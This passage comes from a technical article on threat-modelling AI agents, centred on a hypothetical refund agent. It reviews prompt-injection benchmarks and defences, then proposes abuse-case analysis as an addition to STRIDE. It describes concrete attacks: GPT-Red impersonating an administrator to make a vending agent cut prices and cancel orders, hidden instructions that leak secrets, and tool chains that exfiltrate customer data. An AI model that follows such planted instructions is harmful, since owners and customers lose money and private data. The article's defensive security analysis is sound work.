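| Muse Spark (Meta) | not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | not given | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | not given | 20.8% |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. This result is impressive, but it is statistically compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2%.

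A rate of 0% in one test may also not carry over to another. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports a rate of 0% for Opus 4.5 when it operated a computer with extended thinking on. In the public competition, which switched thinking off for that model, operating a computer was its worst setting, at 1.1%.

OpenAI's progress comes from training against a stronger attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained the attacking model alongside a group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward when it steered a defender, and a defender earned one when it resisted and finished its original task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new methods, which OpenAI then used to train GPT-5.6.

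The results were good on most measures:

- GPT-Red's average success rate in the scenarios of the late-2025 competition fell with each new model, to below 4% for GPT-5.6.
- Human attacks saved from that competition all failed against GPT-5.6, apart from one that the researchers say the grader had scored wrongly.
- GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of direct attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 had resisted 5.2%.

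GPT-5.6 did less well on the hardest attacks that OpenAI had kept out of its training, resisting between just over 50% and 89% of them, depending on the test. Wallace and colleagues chose some of these attacks for their strength, and some of the failures are scoring errors. They still conclude that robustness "remains far from solved".

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 is more robust than its predecessors in every evaluation, but on the benchmark in Anthropic's system card, GPT-5.6 Sol hardly improves on GPT-5.5. One possible explanation is that training made GPT-5.6 resistant to GPT-Red in particular, since OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train the model and to test it. The saved human attacks also failed, which counts against this explanation, but only partly, because Nasr and colleagues found that tests that replay old attacks are misleading. Anthropic helped to develop the benchmark in its system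 card, on which its own model came first.

Tests by people with no stake in the result would help settle this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists five more rounds of the Gray Swan competition between the start of 2026 and August. It also describes a three-week bug bounty in which the public attacks agents in the harnesses that companies sell. A harness can add protections or weaknesses, so those results should be closer to what an owner will experience.

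Other researchers try to change how a model processes untrusted text. CounterSteer, the defence that Russinovich tested, works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. He compared pairs of cases that differed only in whether the model followed an instruction in a tool result, and found an activation pattern associated with following it. CounterSteer subtracts this pattern from the activations for all text the model reads from a tool. It doesn't try to identify suspicious text, so an attacker has no detector to fool.

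On five open models, CounterSteer reduced the success rate of attacks in held-out tests from between 21% and 100% to between 0% and 17%, while the models kept 93 to 100% of their performance on most ordinary tasks. Russinovich also tested attackers who adapt, which many designers of earlier defences did not do. On the two models he studied most closely, the success rate of an adaptive attack fell from 67 to 73% to under 19%. None of 2,052 replayed human attacks worked. These are strong results for a method that needs no retraining, but they are the designer's own, and an attacker who succeeds nearly one time in five is still a serious problem. CounterSteer also needs access to the model's internals, so an owner who rents a model through a developer's service can't install it.

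CounterSteer is also less effective when the attacker changes only a detail of a legitimate call, such as which card gets a refund. All these gains are against planted instructions, so a model could score 0% on every benchmark above and still be misled by the false claim about the lamp. The closest measurement of that risk is Smith and colleagues' experiment, which had one agent deceive another.

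### Repeated attempts

A low rate per attempt can still mean that an attacker will probably succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Anthropic has reported a 1% success rate against an attacker who adapts and combines several known techniques, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a meaningful risk. At 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Other values give:

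| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |

The refund agent reads 500 tickets a day. Even at Opus 5's 0.2% rate, an attacker who could send that many tickets would have a better than even chance of succeeding within a day.

But real attempts are not independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overstates the attacker's chances when some tasks are much harder to attack than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for Opus 4.5 of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. Such a gap can arise if, for example, attacks succeed 10% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the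 other half. The average rate is then 5%, but the attacker can't succeed on more than half of the tasks, however many attempts they make.

The formula underestimates an attacker's chance of success when the attacker learns from failure. Wallace and colleagues compared attackers that made independent attempts with attackers that saw each result before trying again. Given the same number of attempts, the attackers that saw their results succeeded more often, and their advantage tended to grow with more attempts.

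It also leaves out what happens after the first success. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. So once a ticket has steered the refund agent, the attacker can send it again from another account, with perhaps a 50% chance of success instead of 1%. The universal attacks in the competition are an extreme case. One family of nearly identical texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

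With 100 attempts at an average success rate of 1%, the expected number of successes is one, whether or not the attempts are independent. An owner can use this figure to estimate average losses. The formula is for estimating whether an attack that must never succeed will succeed at least once.

### Laboratory rates and real attacks

These rates don't give the probability that an agent will be attacked. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's figures measure attempts in test environments, not the chance of a breach in a real product. To estimate that chance, an owner also needs to know how many people will try to attack the agent, how skilled they are and how much they know about it. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers through EchoLeak, although the flaw was serious.

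Laboratory attacks can still work on deployed agents. An agent runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it takes messages from staff, sets prices and orders stock. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then attacked the real agent and met all three of its goals. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. To get the price cut, GPT-Red made a message look as if it came from a trusted administrator. The agent was allowed to set prices as low as $0.50, so this attack stayed within its limits and counts as coercion under the four questions.

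Field data from criminal attacks is scarcer. In the Nx attack, agents followed the malware's instructions on about 26% of the machines that GitGuardian examined. This is much higher than the rates in the newest system cards, but the comparison is loose because the malware prompted the agents as the user, while most benchmark attackers can only plant text for the agent to find.

Whether a team can rely on the model to refuse depends on how much harm one successful attack would do. If the shop receives five hostile tickets a day, 1% of them work, and nobody reuses a ticket that worked, it will make an improper refund about once every 20 days and lose at most $150 each time. Many shops would accept that loss, but few could accept the same success rate for tickets that ask for other customers' order details, because it would mean a privacy breach just as often.

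## Why standard threat-modelling methods miss the coerced agent

Before the agent handles its first ticket, the shop should decide whether it can accept an occasional improper refund. Teams usually make that decision in a threat model. Many would build theirs with STRIDE, Microsoft's list of six kinds of threat. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes STRIDE as a de facto baseline. A team that applies STRIDE to the refund agent in the ordinary way will find useful threats, but will probably miss the false claim about the lamp.

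### STRIDE applied to the refund agent

The six letters stand for:

- Spoofing: pretending to be someone or something else.
- Tampering: changing data or code without the right to do so.
- Repudiation: denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise.
- Information disclosure: exposing data to someone who should not see it.
- Denial of service: making a system unavailable to the people who need it.
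- Elevation of privilege: gaining the ability to do something that the rules forbid.

The analyst starts from a data-flow diagram, which in its basic form has four kinds of element: external entities (people and systems outside the analyst's control), processes, data stores and data flows. For each element, the analyst works through the categories that tend to affect that kind. For the refund agent, with a trust boundary between the customer and the shop's systems, the result might look like this:

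| Element | Threat | Category | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer (external entity) | Someone sends a ticket in another customer's name | Spoofing | Require a login |
| Customer (external entity) | A customer denies having asked for a refund | Repudiation | Keep signed records |
| Ticket in transit (data flow) | An outsider alters the ticket | Tampering | Encrypt the connection |
| Harness and model (process) | A flood of tickets uses up the shop's model budget | Denial of service | Limit tickets per customer |
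| Order records (data store) | An outsider reads the database | Information disclosure | Restrict access |
| Refund tool (process) | An intruder changes the tool's code | Tampering | Check the code before it runs |
| Refund tool (process) | A refund above $150 gets through | Elevation of privilege | Test the limit |

All of these threats are worth fixing, but an analyst can answer every question in the table correctly and still miss the false claim about the $90 lamp. The customer logged in under their own name, and the ticket arrived exactly as they wrote it. The model and tools are as the shop deployed them. The refund is under $150 and goes to the card used for the purchase.

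Four assumptions lead to that result. Teams rarely state them, because they are mostly safe for conventional software.

### "Components do what they were specified to do"

An analyst can say what the payment service will do with a $200 refund request, because its developers specified that behaviour. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security-testing company Bishop Fox, recommends STRIDE for applications whose components behave this predictably. Most of the refund agent's components do, including the payment service, the order database and the harness's code.

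The model has no comparable specification. The shop's instructions describe what the shop wants, but nobody can work out from them exactly what the model will do with a given ticket. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) lists predictable behaviour among the security assumptions that agents will probably break, though it acknowledges that modern software is already hard to predict. The AI part of a system is also hard to place on the diagram. Bishop Fox describes it as a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor all at once, and says it may be a trusted insider to one process and a hostile outsider to another.

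A team can partly work around this by assuming that the model may request any action its tools allow, as David C recommends for prompt injection. This shows what an attacker could make the agent do, but not which of those actions would be wrong. To tell whether a $90 refund is correct for a given ticket or a loss, the analyst needs to know the agent's purpose, which data-flow diagrams have no symbol for.

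### "Harm requires crossing a permission boundary"

Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes the conventional procedure of dividing the system into components, finding the trust boundaries and listing the threats at each one. This focuses the analysis on whatever might cross a boundary without permission. OpenAI's enterprise guide warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorised to take there.

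Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, show how much can go wrong when every permission is valid. They studied Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in which signed records called mandates set out what a shopping agent may buy and pay. One of their demonstrations works like this:

1. A user asks the agent to buy one camera for no more than $50.
2. A dishonest merchant's catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80. The merchant's quote tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee.
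3. A second agent should warn the user about any such difference, but a recent update loosened its instructions. It accepts the merchant's explanation.
4. The user sees the $80 ceiling described as headroom for the checkout and approves it.
5. The merchant charges $80 for the camera, and every signature is valid.

The merchant forged nothing and broke no cryptographic check. The example is limited because the user did approve the higher ceiling, and because the researchers had to build their own test system when no complete public deployment of AP2 existed.

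The assumption that harm requires a forbidden action was false long before AI agents. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in the directory that held the billing file, so a user could make it overwrite that file, and a clerk who may approve invoices can approve a friend's. Experienced analysts already look for misuse of legitimate authority, so a team that checks only for forbidden actions can correct that bad habit without a new method.

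### "Data does not choose actions"

On a data-flow diagram, the arrow from the customer to the agent represents information for the agent to work on. Data has always influenced what programs do. For example, an order for ten teapots leads to a different shipment from an order for one, but a developer wrote the code for both cases and could test it.

In *Every Component Passed Review*, a talk at the 2026 TROOPERS security conference, Schneider pointed out that nobody writes out the cases for an agent, whose model has no separate channel for instructions.

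On the diagram, the arrow from the customer ends at the model, but the customer's ticket can affect every arrow that leaves the model, including those to the payment service and the email tool. The diagram looks the same whether the model only quotes the ticket in a reply or takes the payee from it. A team can fill this gap in the notation by drawing extra lines from each outside input to each action it could influence, but the result may be hard to read for an agent with many inputs and tools.

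### "Components can be reviewed one at a time"

Schneider's talk takes its title from this assumption. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, a longer article, applies STRIDE to an office assistant part by part, with these results:

- Email intake passes, because access to the mailbox is authenticated and limited.
- Document retrieval passes, because the system filters what it fetches.
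- The model passes, because only authorised people can reach it and its instructions.
- The tool connectors pass, because each tool is on an approved list and checks permissions.

An attack like EchoLeak can get data out of an AI assistant through an email the assistant retrieves. Schneider argues that STRIDE has no category for an attacker's text that stays in the agent's context and affects later decisions. Reviewing each component separately also treats the retrieved email, the agent's change of plan and the leak as unrelated events, even though each leads to the next.

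A hypothetical customer-service system in Schneider's talk is a clearer example than EchoLeak, where two of the controls around the model had gaps that a thorough review might have caught. In the hypothetical system, one agent talks to customers, another looks up documents, a payment agent changes accounts and moves money, and a supervisor agent handles approvals and logs. The customer-facing agent passes on an instruction hidden in a customer's ticket, and the payment agent acts on it because it treats messages from other agents as authoritative. Every agent followed the protocol, so the supervisor logs the transaction as legitimate.

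Experiments also suggest that the way an agent's parts are arranged affects its security. In *Agent-Fence*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues put the same model into eight agent designs and attacked them only through channels meant for outside input. The average rate of security failures ranged from 29% for LangGraph to 51% for AutoGPT, a difference that a review of the model alone could not have predicted. The exact rates deserve caution, because the paper marks all eight designs as failing at least 30% of the time under direct prompt injection, yet also reports that attacks centred on prompts succeeded less than 20% of the time.

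However, analysts review components separately only out of habit. Schneider acknowledges that an analyst who applies STRIDE to the whole attack path, from the email to the leak, will see the problem. He presents his method as an addition to traditional threat modelling and thinks STRIDE still works for the parts of a system that suit a component-by-component review.

### Why a vulnerability count comes out clean

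Many organisations also run scanners, which compare their software with lists of known vulnerabilities or search its code for risky patterns. *Why Threat Modeling is the Best Defense for AI Agents* (2026), published by Snyk, which sells such scanners, explains how a dangerous agent can pass these scans. The agent in its example has one tool that fetches the logs when a software build fails and another that posts a summary as a public comment. An attacker hides instructions in the description of a proposed code change, and the agent copies four secrets from the logs into its comment. The credentials are valid and both tools work as designed, so an analysis of the code finds no injection flaw.

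Snyk slightly overstates its case in claiming that every check passes, because logs that contain live keys are themselves a fault that a search for exposed secrets could find. The refund agent doesn't have that fault. Its software could be fully up to date, with no CVE against any part of it, and it could still pay every false claim it received. A CVE record describes a flaw in a particular product, but the route from a ticket to a refund exists because this shop connected this input to these tools. Puppala and colleagues similarly attribute many of the most severe agent failures to design decisions about what to trust rather than to patchable bugs.

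Better tools can find some of these routes. *ACaM* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf static analysis, which examines code without running it, cannot follow the step where a model's output becomes a tool call. It concludes that such analysis is inadequate for agents unless it represents that step explicitly. Language models were much better at reconstructing attack chains, with scores of 0.888 and 0.903.

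Aviv and colleagues' scanner for AP2 combines code checks, simulated attacks and a language model's comparison of the different parts. It found all six planted threats in one type of deployment but only half the threats in another. In one threat that it missed completely, several sub-agents each took an acceptable step, but the steps together exceeded what the user wanted.

### The case for the old methods

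Many specialists doubt that agents require a new approach. Adrienne Dandy, of the consultancy Shostack + Associates, calls traditional threat modelling "the ultimate survival skill" for teams under pressure to release AI products quickly. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* uses STRIDE for software built to control agents.

The existing categories can cover coercion. A customer whose ticket causes an improper refund has gained elevated privileges, because customers have no right to issue refunds, but this classification requires the analyst to consider the customer's privileges as well as the agent's. An instruction hidden in a ticket could count as tampering with the agent's prompt, or as spoofing if it pretends to come from the shop. Sophos' *Unravelling the attack surface of AI systems* lists prompt injection under both. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a systematic review,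 reinterprets each of the six categories for language models and applies them to complete scenarios.

The problem also predates AI agents. Shops have long dealt with dishonest returns, and call centres train their staff to resist callers who invent emergencies. Security testers use the term "business-logic abuse" for attacks that use a website's legitimate features in ways its owner never wanted, such as redeeming one discount code fifty times. An analyst who writes abuse cases, short accounts of how someone might misuse a feature, would probably think of the lying customer within minutes. Salesforce's *Identify and Manage AI Agent Risks* warns that even the best STRIDE analysis won't catch every risk that comes from how a business uses its agents. A defender of STRIDE could agree and say that a technical checklist was never meant to replace knowledge of the business.

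Teams also missed threats when they used STRIDE to analyse conventional software. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation that found the method time-consuming and prone to such false negatives. Some of what a team misses in an agent might therefore come from haste or inexperience.

This defence is convincing about the categories, but a category helps only if it makes someone think of the threat. A category can also suggest the wrong remedy. The usual response to elevation of privilege is a stricter permission check, which the refund for the lamp would pass. Newer labels have the same weakness. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) examined five documented attacks and found that some needed completely different defences even though they shared a label from a widely used list of language-model risks.

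### Attempts to extend STRIDE

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE, "A", for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe tool use. Its software reads a system diagram and lists the threats, using models trained on about 1,200 automatically generated examples. Before training, one model found only prompt injection in a sample diagram, but afterwards it also found poisoned context and unsafe tool calls. The paper claims a significant gain in accuracy, but its evidence is training curves and examples like this one, with no detection rate to compare with plain STRIDE.

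*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong, 2026) adapts the STRIDE categories as part of a six-phase security assessment. In a test on one chatbot, the attack success rate fell from 80% to 15%. This drop is encouraging, but it mainly reflects the repairs made after the assessment, and another method might have led to the same repairs.

Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, keeps his four questions but offers a new mnemonic for answering "What can go wrong?" in the parts of a system that use language models. Threat Modeling Book's *Why PHANTOM-B?* describes it as a quick tool for engineers on tight deadlines. Shostack is one of the best-known advocates of traditional threat modelling, so the fact that he wrote a separate list suggests that STRIDE alone does not prompt the right ideas about language models.

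Two studies compare the threats found with different methods. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three methods designed for AI systems to a real company's software, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports. They found prompt injection with two of the methods, but not with the one based on STRIDE. None of the three led them to "excessive agency", a standard term for giving a language model more power to act than is safe, which is probably the closest label for the refund agent's problem. The study covered only one system, and the researchers had to judge which findings matched which risks. After reading the results, a member of the company's development team called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", so even a simple list that names the threat can be useful.

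Aviv and colleagues had a catalogue of 48 threats to AP2, which they had compiled with MAESTRO, a method that concentrates on agents and how they interact. They then used STRIDE-GPT, a program in which a language model performs the STRIDE analysis, to see how many of the same threats it would find. (They considered testing ASTRIDE and STRIDE-AI too, but found no public materials that would let them reproduce those analyses.) STRIDE-GPT found 32 of the 48, at least in part:

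| Kind of threat | Found, fully or partly | In the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Authority spoofing | 8 | 9 |
| Supply chain and sources of trust | 9 | 13 |
| Transaction state | 6 | 9 |
| Semantic manipulation | 6 | 10 |
| Accountability | 3 | 7 |

Semantic manipulation, in which a valid mandate differs from what the user intended, is the threat closest to coercion. STRIDE-GPT found more than half of these cases, though it did worse on them than on authority spoofing, a traditional strength of STRIDE. The numbers are small, and the researchers ran the program only once for each of five types of deployment. It is also unclear how much STRIDE contributed to the results, because the program's language model, GPT-5.3, had very likely been trained on material about prompt injection. A human team working only from STRIDE's six category names might find fewer of these threats.

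### What a careful analysis still misses

A team could find some of the coercion that the refund agent's original table leaves out by treating a logged-in customer as a possible attacker, following a ticket through the model to every tool, and considering all six STRIDE categories along the way. If a ticket gets the agent to send another customer's order to a stranger, that is information disclosure. If it gets the agent to refund other people's orders to the sender's card, that is elevation of privilege, because the sender has no right to the money. A team that overlooks these threats has probably checked only the agent's permissions, one component at a time, and can correct this while still using STRIDE.

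The lamp case is harder because no permission rule forbids the refund. The refund is wrong only because of a fact about the lamp and a policy about breakages, and the diagram shows neither. Extra lines on the diagram would show that the ticket influences the refund, but that is also true of every honest claim. A seventh threat category would remind the analyst to consider hostile tickets, but the analyst would still have nothing to compare the refund with. The method lacks a statement of purpose, which the shop has to supply by writing down which refunds it owes and what evidence it requires.

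## Building a threat model that includes coercion

The shop can write that statement of purpose first and build the rest of its threat model on it. The full method has seven steps:

1. Write the purpose as statements that someone can check.
2. List every tool with the worst use its permissions allow.
3. List every source (an input that an outsider can influence) and who can write to it.
4. Pair the sources with the sinks (actions that become harmful when an outsider influences them).
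5. Write an abuse case for each pair, giving the actor, the input, the permitted actions and the harm.
6. Combine actions that are harmless individually.
7. Rank the results by harm and reach.

These steps look only for coercion. The shop still needs STRIDE, or something like it, to find stolen keys and tampered tools.

### The purpose as checkable statements

"Refund customers who deserve it" is too vague to check. A checkable statement comes with the evidence that would settle the matter. The shop might write these:

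| No. | Statement | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent looks up only orders placed by the customer who wrote the ticket | The customer's login and the order record |
| 2 | A refund goes to the payment method that paid for the order | The payment record |
| 3 | Refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid | The order and payment records |
| 4 | The customer reported the problem within 30 days of delivery | The delivery date and the ticket's date |
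| 5 | A refund above $50 for damage needs a photograph of the damage | The ticket's attachments |
| 6 | The item really was damaged, wrong or missing | Nothing that the shop holds |
| 7 | The agent emails only the customer who wrote the ticket, about that customer's own orders | The address on the account and the text of the email |
| 8 | The agent pays every refund that meets the other conditions | A review of closed tickets |

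A program could check the first four statements from the shop's records. It could also confirm that a ticket has a photograph attached, but a person has to look at the photograph to see whether the lamp is broken, and even then it may be somebody else's lamp. Nobody can check statement 6 from the shop's records, but it is worth writing down because it shows exactly where the shop relies on customers' honesty.

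Statement 8 is there because an attacker can also do harm by getting an agent to do nothing, as the makers of Mini Shai-Hulud tried to do with malware scanners. A list of prohibitions alone would miss such attacks.

Writing the statements can expose problems before anyone has thought about attackers. For example, the $150 cap applies even to the $40 teapot, so the agent is allowed to give the customer $110 more than they paid.

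### The worst permitted use of each tool

For the second step, the team can follow David C's rule and assume the attacker has direct access to the tools, so nobody has to guess whether the model would comply.

| Tool | Intended use | Worst permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Order look-up | Read the order that a ticket is about | Read every order on record, with names and addresses |
| Refund | Return the price of an eligible order | Refund $150 on every order on record, all to one card |
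| Email | Answer the customer | Send any text to any address in the shop's name |

Nothing limits the agent to one order per ticket, so the refund entry is much worse than the $75,000 a day the agent would pay out if every ticket ended in one refund at the cap. If the shop has 20,000 orders on record, the worst permitted use is to refund them all, which would cost $3 million. A single ticket could start these refunds, since an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one turn.

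This figure is an upper limit. The model would probably refuse to continue long before the 20,000th refund, and the shop might run out of money even sooner. But without calculating it, the shop would not have noticed that none of its own rules would stop the payments.

The email entry is easy to overlook because sending email seems harmless compared with moving money. An attacker who could write the shop's emails could ask its customers to "confirm" their card details, and the message would come from an address they trust.

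### Who can write what the agent reads

A team that lists only the obvious input, the ticket, will miss several others.

| What the agent reads | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| Ticket text | Any customer, or anyone at all if the form needs no login |
| Photographs attached to a ticket | The same people |
| Gift message and delivery instructions in the order record | Whoever placed the order |
| Delivery status in the order record | The courier's staff |
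| Replies from the payment service | The payment company |
| The shop's instructions and the tool descriptions | The shop's staff and the tools' developers |

Outsiders wrote parts of the order record, even though it looks like internal data. *Mapping the Agent Before Anyone Attacks It* (Stevens, 2026) finds the same problem in a worked threat model of a company's operations agent, which reads tickets, queries a database and sends email. Outsiders' text can reach that agent through the ticketing service, the document store and database fields that customers fill in. The agent also sends some of its emails to the people who can write that text, so an attacker may be able to see the result of each attempt.

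Employees can also misuse a source that outsiders cannot access. Bhavsar, Branconier and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital agent in *OWASP ASI02*, a guide from the vendor Galileo. The agent summarises treatment guidelines for physicians. Someone with permission to edit the hospital's internal wiki hides an instruction in one of the guidelines, and the agent then reports inflated opioid doses. The team therefore needs to know who can write to each source, wherever it is stored.

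The photographs are on the list only because of statement 5. That rule makes lying harder, but it also gives attackers another input, because a photograph can contain text.

The shop can leave the last two rows to the rest of its threat model, because anyone who tampers with the instructions, the tool descriptions or the payment service is attacking a component, which is compromise rather than coercion. The coercion analysis then covers the ticket text, the photographs, the customer-written fields and the delivery status.

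### Pairing sources with sinks

Source-sink analysis comes from conventional software security, where analysts check whether data from an untrusted input can reach a dangerous operation, such as a database command. OpenAI applies it to agents. To do much harm, an attacker needs both a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context).

In an attack that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025, the source was an email that looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, and the sink was ChatGPT's ability to send information to an outside address. The email led ChatGPT to find an employee's name and address in the user's inbox and submit them to a supposed compliance system. The attack worked in half of the tests with one particular user request.

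The refund agent has two obvious sinks, the refund tool and the email tool. Order look-up is not a sink by itself, because its results go only into the agent's prompt. Four sources and two sinks give eight source-sink pairs. In ordinary software, an analyst could rule out many pairs by showing that no path connects the source to the sink. But the refund agent's model reads all four sources in one prompt and can call either tool, so every source is connected to every sink.

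The team therefore needs another way to decide which pairs matter. David C quotes a design rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the refund agent from paying refunds. But the team can also use it to check whether the person who wrote each pair's source could take the action without the agent. A customer can't issue refunds or send email in the shop's name, so every pair whose source a customer wrote stays on the list. If a manager who is allowed to approve refunds wrote the ticket, the ticket and refund pair would come off the list.

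Only one of the eight pairs, delivery status and email, seems unimportant, since a false status would mostly lead the agent to send a customer wrong information about a parcel. The photographs and customer-written fields lead to the same harms as the ticket text, so they don't need their own abuse cases. The team should still record them as separate routes, because a filter that scans only tickets would miss an instruction in a gift message.

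### Writing the abuse cases

John McDermott and Chris Fox proposed abuse cases in 1999. Developers were already writing use cases, short descriptions of how a person would use a system to do a task. An abuse case also describes a complete interaction, but the result harms the system, one of the people involved or someone else with a stake in it. McDermott and Fox also described the attacker's resources, skills and objectives.

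Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl developed a closely related technique, the misuse case, which they described most fully in 2005. They draw misuse cases in black on the same diagram as the ordinary use cases, with arrows showing which use cases each one threatens. The analyst can then go through the features one at a time and ask how someone might use each against the owner.

Neither technique requires a broken component or an exceeded permission, so both can describe the customer who lies about a lamp:

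- **Actor:** a customer with a valid login, who wants money and has no technical skill.
- **Input:** the text of a ticket and, because the lamp cost $90, a photograph.
- **Permitted actions:** look up the customer's own order, then refund $90 to the card that paid for it.
- **Harm:** the shop loses $90 and statement 6 is false.

The entry leaves out the ticket's wording because an attacker can easily change it. OpenAI reports that filters meant to separate malicious inputs from regular ones usually miss fully developed attacks. Recognising such an attack is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. The permitted actions are a more stable basis for an abuse case, because the attack has to end in a refund whatever story the customer tells.

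To find more cases, the team can use OpenAI's comparison between an agent and a human support worker. An employer gives support workers rules, and its other systems flag suspicious emails and limit how much each customer can receive. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human in the same position would have and giving the agent the same ones.

The comparison is also a good way to find threats, because experienced support staff know how customers cheat. OpenAI mentions customers who claim a refund never went through. This gives a new abuse case for the refund agent, in which a customer who has already received $40 for the teapot says the money never arrived, and the agent pays again. The two refunds total $80, which is within the $150 cap but breaks statement 3.

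The refund agent doesn't remember earlier tickets, so an attacker can try the same story on it repeatedly. A human worker would probably remember hearing that story yesterday, and would hesitate before emailing 20,000 orders to a stranger. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but adds that using one won't always be feasible or worth the cost.

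### Combining permitted actions

The abuse cases so far each depend on one harmful action, but actions that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. Looking up an order and then sending an email can leak a customer's address. Stevens points out that each tool usually has an owner and an access review, but the chain between the tools often has neither. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a software security non-profit, warns that agents can chain tools in ways that bypass each tool's restrictions. For example, an agent may retrieve sensitive data with one tool and then include it in an answer visible to the user.

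Bhavsar and colleagues give an example from a bank. Someone posing as a new relationship manager asks an agent to collect the holdings of all the richest clients and put them in a shared table, supposedly for a dashboard. The agent is allowed to read client data and write to the table, which the attacker can open with ordinary reporting software.

The refund agent is small enough for the team to check every combination of two actions. Three tools give nine ordered pairs, counting repeats. The important ones are:

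- **Look up, then email.** The agent sends one customer's order to someone else.
- **Look up, then refund.** The agent finds other people's orders and refunds them to the attacker's card. The attacker doesn't even need to know an order number.
- **Refund, then refund.** The agent repeats a payment, on the same order or on many.
- **Email, then email.** The agent sends the same fraudulent message to many customers.
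- **Refund, then email.** The confirmation email tells the attacker which story worked.

Repetition is easy to miss because each step looks the same as the one before. Bhavsar and colleagues cite an AI ordering agent at Taco Bell that ordered 18,000 glasses of water in one session, using an authorised tool each time. They describe the episode as accidental.

Checking every combination of tools becomes impractical as the number of tools grows. With 20 tools there are 400 ordered pairs and 8,000 sequences of three. A team with that many tools can instead start from each sink and work backwards, asking what the agent must have read or done first for the action to be harmful.

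### The finished threat model

In the last step, the team sorts the cases by harm, the worst loss that one successful attempt could cause. For cases with similar harm, it uses reach, the number of people who could try. The team leaves out likelihood, which many risk methods also score, because the likelihood of steering changes with each new model and attacker, and a ranking based on it would soon be out of date.

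The finished table for the refund agent has seven rows:

| Rank | Actor | Input | Permitted actions | Worst harm | Statements broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone who can open a ticket or place an order | Ticket, photograph or gift message | Look up many orders and email them to an outside address | Personal data of every customer on record | 1, 7 |
| 2 | Same | Same | Look up many orders and refund them all to one card | $150 for each order on record | 1, 2 |
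| 3 | Same | Same | Send the attacker's text to many addresses | Customers defrauded in the shop's name | 7 |
| 4 | Customer | False claim of damage | Refund the customer's own order | $150 per order | 6 |
| 5 | Courier's employee | False report that a parcel was lost | Refund a friend's order that arrived | $150 per order | 6 |
| 6 | Customer | False claim that a refund never arrived | Refund the same order again | $110 on a $40 order | 3 |
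| 7 | Courier's employee | False report that a parcel arrived | Refuse a refund that the shop owes | The customer loses the price of the order | 8 |

A leak comes first in the table, ahead of a wrongful refund, because the shop can try to recover the money but can't take back a customer's address. Another shop might reasonably swap the first two rows.

Two of the top three cases depend on the email tool. A team that thought of the agent mainly as a way to pay refunds would have focused mostly on the payment service, which has the only existing limit. The lying customer, who is missing from the STRIDE table, ranks fourth. The shop has now recorded this threat and can decide to accept it.

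### Putting a price on the refunds

When the harm is financial, the shop can estimate an average loss. Suppose 200 of the day's 500 tickets are hostile, 2% of those succeed, and each success costs $150. The expected loss is 200 × 0.02 × $150, or $600 a day. If all 200 succeed, the shop loses $30,000.

These figures are illustrative, and 200 hostile tickets would be a heavy attack. The gap between $600 and $30,000 matters more than either number. If the tickets succeed or fail independently, the daily loss stays close to the average and exceeds $1,500 on only about one day in 400. But an attacker who finds a text that works will send it again, so the successes won't be independent.

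If the first success comes with the 50th ticket, the average wait at a 2% success rate, and the same text then works half the time, roughly as in the Gray Swan reruns, the remaining 150 tickets bring about 75 more refunds. The shop then loses 76 × $150, or $11,400, nearly 20 times the original estimate. The shop should therefore treat $600 as the cost of many unconnected cheats and use a figure closer to $30,000 for one organised attacker.

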